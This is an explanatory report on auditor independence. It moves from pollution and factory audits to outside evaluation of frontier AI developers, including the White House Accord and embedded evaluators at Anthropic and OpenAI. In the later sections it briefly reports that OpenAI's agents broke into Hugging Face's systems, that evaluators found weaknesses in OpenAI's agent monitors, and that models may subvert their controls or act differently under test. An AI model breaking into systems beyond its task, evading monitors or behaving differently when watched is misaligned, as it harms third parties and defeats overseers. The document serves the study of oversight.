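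Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly selected 233 of the plants for a new audit system and left the other 240 under the existing one. The experiment covered the audits of 2009 and 2010 and changed four things for the selected plants:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
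- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool of research funds instead of payment from the plant. The fee was 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a small margin.
- Staff of independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, or second measurements of the same pollutants at the same places. They re-measured a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew that back-checks would happen but not where.
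- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineering colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants still audited under the old system, without warning the auditors or passing the results to the regulator. These measurements gave the researchers an independent check on the audits, which nearly all the older cases lack.

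Under the old system, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, while the back-checks indicated that only about 56% were. So about 29% of all readings were false reports of compliance. The gap was widest for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney smoke. Auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Of the auditors' dust readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

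The most likely explanation for the gap is that many auditors did not measure at all and wrote down a number that would attract no attention. Plants could also have produced a gap by running their filters harder on the day of an audit, since they knew the date in advance and the back-checks came without notice. But a plant would find it hard to steer its emissions to just under the limit. The back-checks also found more plants with very low dust levels than the auditors had reported, and an auditor trying only to flatter its clients would have reported those low readings.

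The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some false reporting remained. At the selected plants, 39% of reported dust readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

The researchers could also compare audit firms with themselves, because 9 of 42 firms in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new system than at plants that hired and paid them. Honest firms signing up for the experiment cannot explain this result, since the same firms reported differently under the two systems in the same year. When the researchers instead measured how far each report differed from its back-check, the difference between the systems was about as large as before, but the sample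 was smaller and the difference could have been due to chance.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues surveyed the plants again and found that pollution was also lower under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). The fall was mainly in water pollution. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduced the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, including those plants' records of past violations.

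Pollution fell, but the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties explain the difference. It sent a closure warning to plants just over the limit, or cut off their electricity or water, in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore risked the most from an honest audit, and they were the ones that cleaned up. Honest audits reduced pollution only as far as the regulator was prepared to act on them.

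### Why the experiment cannot isolate the fee

The four changes affected different parts of the incentive condition. Random assignment brought r close to zero because a plant could no longer replace an auditor who reported a violation. The central pool stopped plants from making payment depend on the result, and the higher fee covered the cost of measuring. Back-checks raised q, the chance of exposure. With the invented numbers used earlier, a 20% chance would make honesty the better choice once L exceeded \$25,000, compared with \$500,000 at a 1% chance. Pay for accuracy made L definite, because an inaccurate auditor lost money on every audit.

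Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as one package, so they could not measure what each contributed. Splitting the 473 plants into a group for each change would have left the groups too small to give useful estimates. They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. Without any checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, the fee would still not cover the measurements.

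Reported pollution at the selected plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when pay for accuracy began, with no similar jump at the other plants. The researchers attribute this to the new pay scheme, although anything else that changed for the selected plants at that time could have caused it. There is weaker evidence that back-checks mattered by themselves. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old system reported more accurately at other such plants, perhaps because they realised that they could now be checked there too.

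Extra income alone seems to have done little to make auditors honest. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees above what plants had been paying, but proper measurement cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, so the average auditor made no extra profit by taking readings instead of inventing them. If higher income had made firms honest, they should have become honest everywhere, including at the plants that paid them directly.

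The 80% reduction is therefore the combined effect of changing who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid and who checked the work. It doesn't show what would happen if plants still picked their auditors but paid them through an intermediary. Many proposals to end client-pays auditing would change little more than that, so the Gujarat results give them only limited support.

The results also come from two years in one Indian state. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade, for instance if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. They estimate that the system cost about \$1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about \$7,300, mostly from lower pollution, but they call these numbers far from definitive. Using such a design for artificial intelligence (AI) would depend partly on whether anyone can re-measure what an AI auditor reports.

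### Who paid for 16,795 factory audits

Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party directly hires the auditor. Factory auditing is at least a partial exception, because brands often commission the audits themselves. This makes it possible to compare audits by who paid for them.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, obtained the records of one of the world's largest social auditing companies on condition that they not name it. They analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. Garment factories were the largest identified group, and about 70% of the audits took place in China. The researchers counted the recorded violations in areas such as child labour, working hours, wages and safety, and found an average of 6.5 per audit.

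The researchers compared each factory with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything that stayed constant, such as its industry. They also controlled for the year, the number of auditors, how many times the company had audited the factory before and several other differences. The table gives the main results.

| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| Factory or its agent paid, rather than the brand | 8% fewer |
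| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, rather than all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, rather than all-male | 7% more |
| Each extra auditing course taken by the best-trained member | 2% more |
| Longer service by the most experienced member | More, levelling off after about six years |
| A team member had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| Unannounced visit, rather than announced | No clear difference |

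When the factory or its agent paid, an average audit recorded 5.9 violations instead of 6.5. The gap ranged from 6% to 9% when Short and colleagues left out various kinds of audit. It is in the direction the incentive condition would predict, but it is small compared with the 80% reduction in Gujarat.

The two figures measure different things because Duflo and colleagues had a second measurement to check the audits against, while Short and colleagues had only the auditors' own counts. An 8% difference between two counts doesn't show how many violations both kinds of audit missed. If, hypothetically, brand-paid audits found half of all violations, factory-paid audits would have found 46%, and brand-paid auditors would also have missed most of the violations that factory-paid audits missed. The surveys of sexual harassment in Bangladesh and India suggest that auditors miss most cases of some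 abuses, whoever pays.

The payers in this data also had less power than the term "client-pays" suggests. Brands nearly always decided which factories needed an audit and whether the factory or the brand would pay. A factory that paid often could not punish the auditor by switching to another, so r may have been low. When Short and colleagues excluded the few audits under third-party schemes, where the factory might have chosen its own auditor, the gap narrowed from 8% to 6%. That change is well within the margin of error, but it fits the idea that choosing the auditor matters more than paying it, and the Gujarat plants both chose and paid their auditors.

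The 8% may understate the effect of payment across the trade, because all the audits came from a single large company. A factory determined to get a clean report could have gone to a laxer competitor, and its audit would not appear in the records. DeAngelo would also expect a firm of this size, with many clients to lose, to be among the more independent ones.

Some of the 8% could reflect differences between brands rather than who paid. The company's staff told the researchers that a factory's record did not influence the brand's decision about who should pay, but a brand that pays for its own audits may also care more about the results and ask for a stricter inspection. The researchers controlled for the country where each brand had its headquarters but did not compare audits for the same brand under different payment arrangements. They designed the study to examine auditors' characteristics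 and included payment only to keep it from distorting those results.

The findings on auditors' characteristics are better supported, because the company said it assigned staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader on each team. If that is accurate, it did not deliberately send its best-trained people to the worst factories. Short and colleagues ran several more tests and found no sign that it had, but they could not rule out hidden differences and called for randomised experiments. Even if training does affect what auditors find, that would not prove that a particular audit was wrong. Auditors who report more violations are probably better at detecting them, since they gain little by inventing them, but some may record minor faults that others ignore.

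Mixed teams reported more violations than all-male teams, and the gap was almost as large as the one between audits paid for by brands and audits paid for by factories. Short and colleagues suggest that the women who make up most of the workforce in many of these factories speak more openly to female auditors, but they had no data on workers' sex to test this. If they are right, some audits miss abuses for reasons unrelated to money, and changing how auditors are paid would not by itself uncover them.

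Unannounced audits recorded slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference across all audits could be due to chance. When the researchers left out each factory's first audit in the records, unannounced visits recorded about 8% more, a statistically significant difference. Factories may need one audit to learn how to prepare for the next, as the history of Ali Enterprises suggests.

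### Bias that auditors do not notice

The incentive condition describes an auditor who knows the truth and weighs whether to hide it. But an auditor can also favour the client without realising it, by giving the benefit of the doubt on unclear points or by not thinking to ask an awkward question. The fee may still be the cause, since people tend to find reasons to believe what suits them. Because this bias involves no calculation, a higher chance of exposure may do less to prevent it.

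Psychologists had made this argument about financial auditors before either study. Duflo and colleagues cite Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, whose 1997 article *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* and later work suggest that people are psychologically unable to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Short and colleagues draw on the related idea of bounded awareness, the tendency to focus on some information and overlook other information that is just as easy to obtain. An auditor returning to a factory may recheck the problems found last time and miss a new one. An auditor who is friendly with the managers may also come to see things from their side.

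The 4% drop in recorded violations when an auditor returned to a factory is consistent with this account, but also with deliberate leniency towards a familiar client. Research on government inspectors, which Short and colleagues also cite, helps to separate the two explanations. Inspectors who deal repeatedly with the same firms tend to be more lenient and impose milder penalties, even though those firms do not choose or pay them. This suggests that familiarity can weaken an inspection on its own. Several managers told the researchers that sending the same auditor back makes an audit quicker and so cheaper, which gives audit firms a commercial reason to do it.

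The Gujarat results test the stronger claim that auditors cannot be impartial towards clients. The same firms reported far more accurately at plants where the rules had changed, so their misreporting responded to incentives. It's also hard to see how unconscious bias could put 73% of dust readings just below the legal limit. Most of that false reporting was probably deliberate, although some auditors may have considered it harmless paperwork.

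The result may not carry over to audits that rely on judgement. A pollution auditor either takes a reading or invents one, which leaves little room for self-deception. A carbon auditor makes many judgements and can lean slightly towards the project developer on each while believing every one to be fair. Paying for accuracy would be difficult there, because nobody has a correct answer to score the auditor against. Assigning auditors at random would still stop the developer from choosing a sympathetic one, but it would not stop an auditor from growing sympathetic over months of work with the same people.

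## What outside audits of frontier AI developers exist or are promised?

In December 2026, the companies that build frontier AI still choose their own outside evaluators, much as forest companies choose their certifiers. Private agreements have so far played a larger part than laws. Six companies have promised the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, have already given evaluators access, on quite different terms.

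### Laws

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits starting in 2028. Until then, developers and evaluators will decide in individual contracts what outsiders may see and publish, and the statutory auditors may well follow the same practices.

Gujarat's court-ordered pollution audits were inaccurate while plants chose and paid their auditors, which shows that requiring audits by law does not make them accurate. The effect of an audit law therefore depends heavily on who chooses the auditor, where the fee comes from and how much of the report the public can read.

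Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. SB 813, in its first version, would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. This is close to forest certification, with the Attorney General in the role of ASI, FSC's accreditation body. If the Attorney General had designated several bodies, a developer could have looked for the most lenient one. AB 1405, as introduced, would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out any audit that state law requires, and would have given the public a way to report their misconduct. In terms of the incentive condition, such a register raises the auditor's potential loss if the state acts on the complaints.

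The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary code that developers of the most capable models can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for large-scale risks, alongside their own tests. They may skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot appoint one. Developers do the searching, so they choose their own evaluators. Signatories send their risk reports to the EU's AI Office and need to publish a summary only if that would help assess or reduce the risks.

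The Code also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not specify what this means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They add that external evaluators often receive limited access, information and time. A developer could probably call a few weeks of querying a finished model appropriate, and an evaluator who disagreed would have no definition to cite. The Code focuses on testing models, a narrower task than auditing the company that runs them.

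US federal law does not require outside audits, and the FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary arrangement under which the government examines frontier models before public release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). By late September he had moved to a lighter approach that he called corporate "self-policing".

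### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The National Law Review sets out the four layers of control it describes:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and use.
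- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports of the internal team and the outsiders.

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. It also lacks most of the rules that govern forest certification. It sets no auditor qualifications, independence rules or testing methods, and it does not require anything to be published. A company could comply by hiring either a demanding evaluator or a lenient one. An auditor that wrongly cleared a company would risk only its reputation.

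The National Law Review finds these gaps understandable in a short voluntary document, and the Accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to write its steps into law. The Accord's four layers resemble controls that banks and listed companies have long had, but those companies also face regulators, which the Accord does not provide.

The administration met the companies again on 3 December, and SpaceX attended for xAI, which it owns. According to the White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" and announce a process for introducing internal controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee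 meet to review compliance with the Accord.

The auditor is thus due a month before the standards. The gap may do little harm, since a new auditor needs some weeks to start work, but it gives each company time to write the standards after choosing who will apply them. The companies also set these standards themselves, much as a factory might draft its own code of conduct, except that the brand buying the factory's clothes could object. The first board reviews will probably have little audit evidence unless the company gave evaluators access earlier.

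The word "hire" also normally implies that the company pays the auditor, as in the client-pays audits of forests and carbon projects. The Accord referred to partnering with an auditor or evaluator, which left open who would pay. The statement is a summary, and the companies may still find other arrangements, but neither text encourages them to.

Anthropic and OpenAI probably think they are well on the way to meeting the December deadline. OpenAI said its November agreements with evaluators supported its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No official is responsible for deciding whether OpenAI is right.

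### METR inside Anthropic

The most detailed promise predates the Accord. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not its rivals followed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage. The evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments, report incidents" and help assess finished models and the processes that train them. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment.

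In the hard negotiations that followed, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting recounted in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic later became more open. The dispute is hard to avoid because the details a company most wants to keep from competitors, such as how it trained a model, can also be the ones an evaluator needs to judge the model's risks.

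On 15 October Anthropic announced its first agreement under the pledge, with the non-profit METR. Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment, according to the French technology site Clubic. The METR employees do not have access to customer data, legally privileged communications or the architecture of the models, meaning the design of the networks.

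Anthropic says it makes the last exclusion because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, where the stakes justify it. The exclusion should not matter much for many questions. For example, an evaluator can check whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use of a model without knowing how the model is built. The exclusion could matter more when the evaluator judges whether a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing, since the answer may depend partly on the model's design.

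Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly that a redaction went too far, without revealing the hidden content. Garment auditors whose clients wanted findings deleted had no comparable protection.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement as a way to be accountable for information that the company cannot publish because criminals could use it or because it is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions, so readers have to trust the evaluators' judgement, as buyers of certified timber trust the certifier's.

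Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is so far the only organisation in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's rights after that review, and that newer partners get less access until they have shown that they can keep secrets and do the work.

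Anthropic is also developing a partnership with the consultancy Accenture and its AI business Faculty, covering model evaluations, simulated attacks and tests of safeguards. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase but thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work. METR says on its website that it takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts free access to models and computing credits.

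METR has published two reviews of sections of the August risk report since the agreement, according to its list of its work. The 20 October review covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, and the 5 November review covered the risks of AI systems automating AI research. METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before it had anyone embedded there, and both new reviews came within three weeks of the announcement, so the new reviews give little indication of what embedding adds.

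SE Gyges, writing before the terms were public, objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it whenever it likes. The October terms do not resolve this objection. They limit what Anthropic can remove from a report, which is valuable while the arrangement lasts. But no law obliges Anthropic to keep METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

### OpenAI's four assessors

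OpenAI has worked with outside testers since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how organisations examined early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of areas such as deception and offensive hacking. Those exercises tested models, but more recently a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, which METR published in October.

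On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff it calls embedded assessors. That summer its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and California sued the company over its safety record in the same week as the announcement. OpenAI said the assessors would see "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training.

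The four have different tasks. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting whether models deceive their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls placed on itself or on later models. thezvi, a newsletter by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that quotes OpenAI's post at length, lists the four claims that Apollo will test:

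- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its controls.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well. It will set its own priorities within that run and look especially for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR will also assess the monitors themselves if it and OpenAI can agree on the scope. Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

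The table sets out the terms of all five arrangements as the parties have announced them.

| Arrangement | Team and length | Access | Limits on access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Six people; Anthropic pledged ongoing access | Office, company hardware, internal systems roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | METR publishes without veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
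| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Six people; four months | Relevant code and data, training results with the model's reasoning and rewards, queries to checkpoints | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| **METR at OpenAI** | First phase covers one training run | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, monitoring records | That run only | OpenAI says that reports will follow from the programme |
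| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Six weeks; a further eight or so intended in early 2027 | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers | Models, documents and staff that OpenAI has approved | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | Embedded researchers | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Undefined in the announcement | Goodfire will publish what it learns; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

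UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Those grounds are broad, since most of an AI company's internal files could count as intellectual property. Apollo's protection is its right to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work, including which questions it could not assess and how redactions affected its conclusions. It calls these "meta-transparency" rights. A similar right would have let Loblaw's auditor at Rana Plaza tell outsiders that it had not examined the building's structure.

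The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo cannot publish information it learned from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Some such rule is reasonable, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of a story. But it means Apollo can use a worried engineer's remark as a lead but not as evidence, and OpenAI controls much of the access to the evidence that could support it.

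### Employee-level access

Critics accept that OpenAI chose credible organisations, but they complain that Altman promised access like an employee's and that the November terms fall well short of it.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams.

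The limits on conversation probably matter more than they seem to. Coached interviews helped hide abuses from factory auditors. OpenAI's engineers are far better placed than garment workers to speak up, and nobody has reported any coaching. But an employee who has noticed something wrong is more likely to mention it in passing to a colleague than to ask permission to tell an outsider. Von Arx similarly said that employees "help you find your blind spots".

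OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Mowshowitz argues that, justified or not, the dismissals could discourage others from talking to assessors. The three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to, given Altman's public commitment.

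The four OpenAI assessments also fall short of Amodei's proposal, which Altman said he would match. Under that proposal, embedded evaluators would check whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, and Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments does this. Apollo's comes closest, but it will test claims about how OpenAI's models behave, not whether the company keeps its commitments. METR wanted a broader assessment than it got. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed, and METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company, such as the Hugging Face attack.

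Seven weeks before its own agreement, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. It gave three reasons. First, some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Second, many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, which someone who only queries the model cannot see. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo's pilot does not provide that level of access, and Apollo calls it a first step towards broader rights.

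OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet. It told NPR that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time" and to share what it learns. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the access covers some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

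Part of this defence is sound. An evaluator who can query unreleased checkpoints and read training data sees far more than one who tests a finished product. OpenAI also agreed not to redact findings merely because they are unfavourable, a concession similar to the one Anthropic made to METR. But the lack of industry standards does not explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised two months earlier, or than Anthropic had granted a month before. OpenAI linked the programme to the Accord, which has no provision on employee-level access and is much easier to satisfy.

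### Which of these are audits?

An evaluator is an auditor if it reports on claims or standards. METR gave its own test in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an early post asking people not to say that it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. METR called that work informal pilots or research collaborations because it had signed non-disclosure agreements, had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the necessary access, and because there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect the decision to release a model.

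METR's work inside Anthropic is an audit by most of these criteria. It covers the company's practices as well as its models, and METR may publish adverse findings. On the four-level scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues, it probably belongs at the second level, AAL-2, with some features of the third, such as taking no fee. But METR has been there for weeks, whereas AAL-3 calls for years, and it cannot see the architecture. METR can say that Anthropic broke one of its own commitments, but it has no external standard for judging whether those commitments were strict enough. Anthropic has also not committed to delaying a model if METR objects.

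Apollo's pilot is also an audit because it checks stated claims and reports on them publicly, but it covers only four claims and not the rest of the company. Its four-month length and use of internal evidence fit AAL-2 for those claims. METR's first assessment at OpenAI is closer to an investigation because it looks for misbehaviour in a single training run without testing a stated claim. It will become an audit only if METR reports on whether OpenAI's own account of that run was right.

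Transluce is reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to support its safety claims, much as a financial auditor reviews a client's internal controls. But its findings about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, which may include its most capable ones, will go only to OpenAI. SecureBio's review for Anthropic has the same weakness as long as SecureBio needs the company's permission to publish.

Goodfire's work is a research collaboration to help OpenAI train better models. Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, and it does not assess claims on anyone else's behalf. The first phase of Accenture's work for Anthropic is a paid testing service. Either could be valuable to the developer. The Accord contains no definition that would prevent a company from citing one of them as the external auditor it promised the White House by 31 December.

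## Are AI evaluators independent if the companies do not pay them?

METR takes no payment from AI developers for its risk assessments. If the audit fee were the main reason older auditors passed bad operations, refusing it should remove most of the danger. We can check this with the incentive condition, in which the temptation to file a false clean report grows with V, the value of future dealings with the auditee. For a pollution auditor in Gujarat, that value was mostly money. An evaluator of frontier AI also wants other things from a developer, some of which are harder to find elsewhere.

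### Where the money comes from

Most of METR's funding comes from donations. Its supporters include large American foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, pooled funds run by the charity Longview Philanthropy, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free access to their models.

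Donations are a less secure income than fees. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for outside assessments unpredictable and too small for the growing demand. METR must also compete for staff with the companies it assesses. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models, so METR needs people who understand current research.

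*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to develop as larger, established industries have. Apollo does not accept payment that depends on the result, or grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

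Refusing pay that depends on the result is sensible, but it doesn't remove an evaluator's incentive to please a developer to be hired again. KPMG also agrees its fee for certifying a forest before the work begins, but forest certifiers are still tempted by next year's contract. A developer likewise has no need to tie a fee to a favourable finding if it can hire someone else next time. Apollo's ban on side payments and its recusal rule do more to protect independence, because they block rewards that an outsider would struggle to see.

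Goodfire has raised money from investors, including Anthropic in April 2025, and now has researchers embedded at OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. Government institutes have the simplest funding, since taxpayers support them whatever they find. But public funding does not give them access to a company's systems. The US government examines frontier models before release under a voluntary arrangement, so even a state evaluator there needs the developer to agree.

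### What a developer can withhold

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee study the agents' behaviour on its premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR took no payment but estimates that it used about \$400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. Brundage and colleagues expect an entire AAL-1 audit to cost about the same amount.

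The credits were less tempting than a fee of the same size would have been, because METR could not keep them. It used them for the investigation, which involved more than a thousand very long records of what individual agents had done, and it had to have its own AI agents do much of the reading. Accepting credits for this purpose was not taking a bribe, but METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, so losing them would affect that work. METR was already receiving credits from Anthropic and OpenAI when it wrote *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

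Access matters more than credits, because donors could replace \$400,000 but could not supply an unreleased OpenAI model or the logs of OpenAI's agents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Much of METR's research on risks inside these companies would be impossible without this access, and being among the few outsiders who have it helps the researchers' careers.

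METR lists 22 risk assessments from March 2023 to September 2026 and labels 19 of them as partnerships with the companies concerned. The three without company involvement all cover models by the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and run. METR could also test a released American model without its maker's help, as any paying customer can, so the high share of partnerships partly reflects METR's preferences. But METR needs an invitation to examine the internal models and company practices that now concern it most.

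METR has acknowledged that its wish for future access influenced a published report, even though no fee was involved. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR writes that it depends on strong working relationships with companies and was aware that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

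Evaluators may therefore depend more on developers for access than forest certifiers depend on their clients for money. A certifier that loses a client can earn the same fee from another, but an evaluator shut out of OpenAI cannot study OpenAI's systems anywhere else. The certifier can also keep investigating at its own expense, whereas an evaluator without access to a developer's internal systems cannot carry out an audit, however much money it has.

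An auditor's conscience also gives less protection here than in the older cases, where an honest person resists the temptation because it offers private gain at the public's expense. An evaluator who wants to prevent a disaster has a public-spirited reason to stay on good terms with the developer, since next year's model may be more dangerous than this year's. Softening a sentence to keep access to the next model can look like the responsible choice. METR's footnote describes this kind of concern, both about METR's own invitations and about whether developers would invite outsiders at all.

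A developer can also reduce an evaluator's access gradually, without publicly ending the relationship. OpenAI chose the dates covered by the Hugging Face inquiry, which left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The inquiry also did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or planned remedies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a full investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data for similar incidents. A developer that grants only some of this can cite security or trade secrets as its reason for withholding the rest, and outsiders cannot tell whether an earlier unwelcome report influenced the decision.

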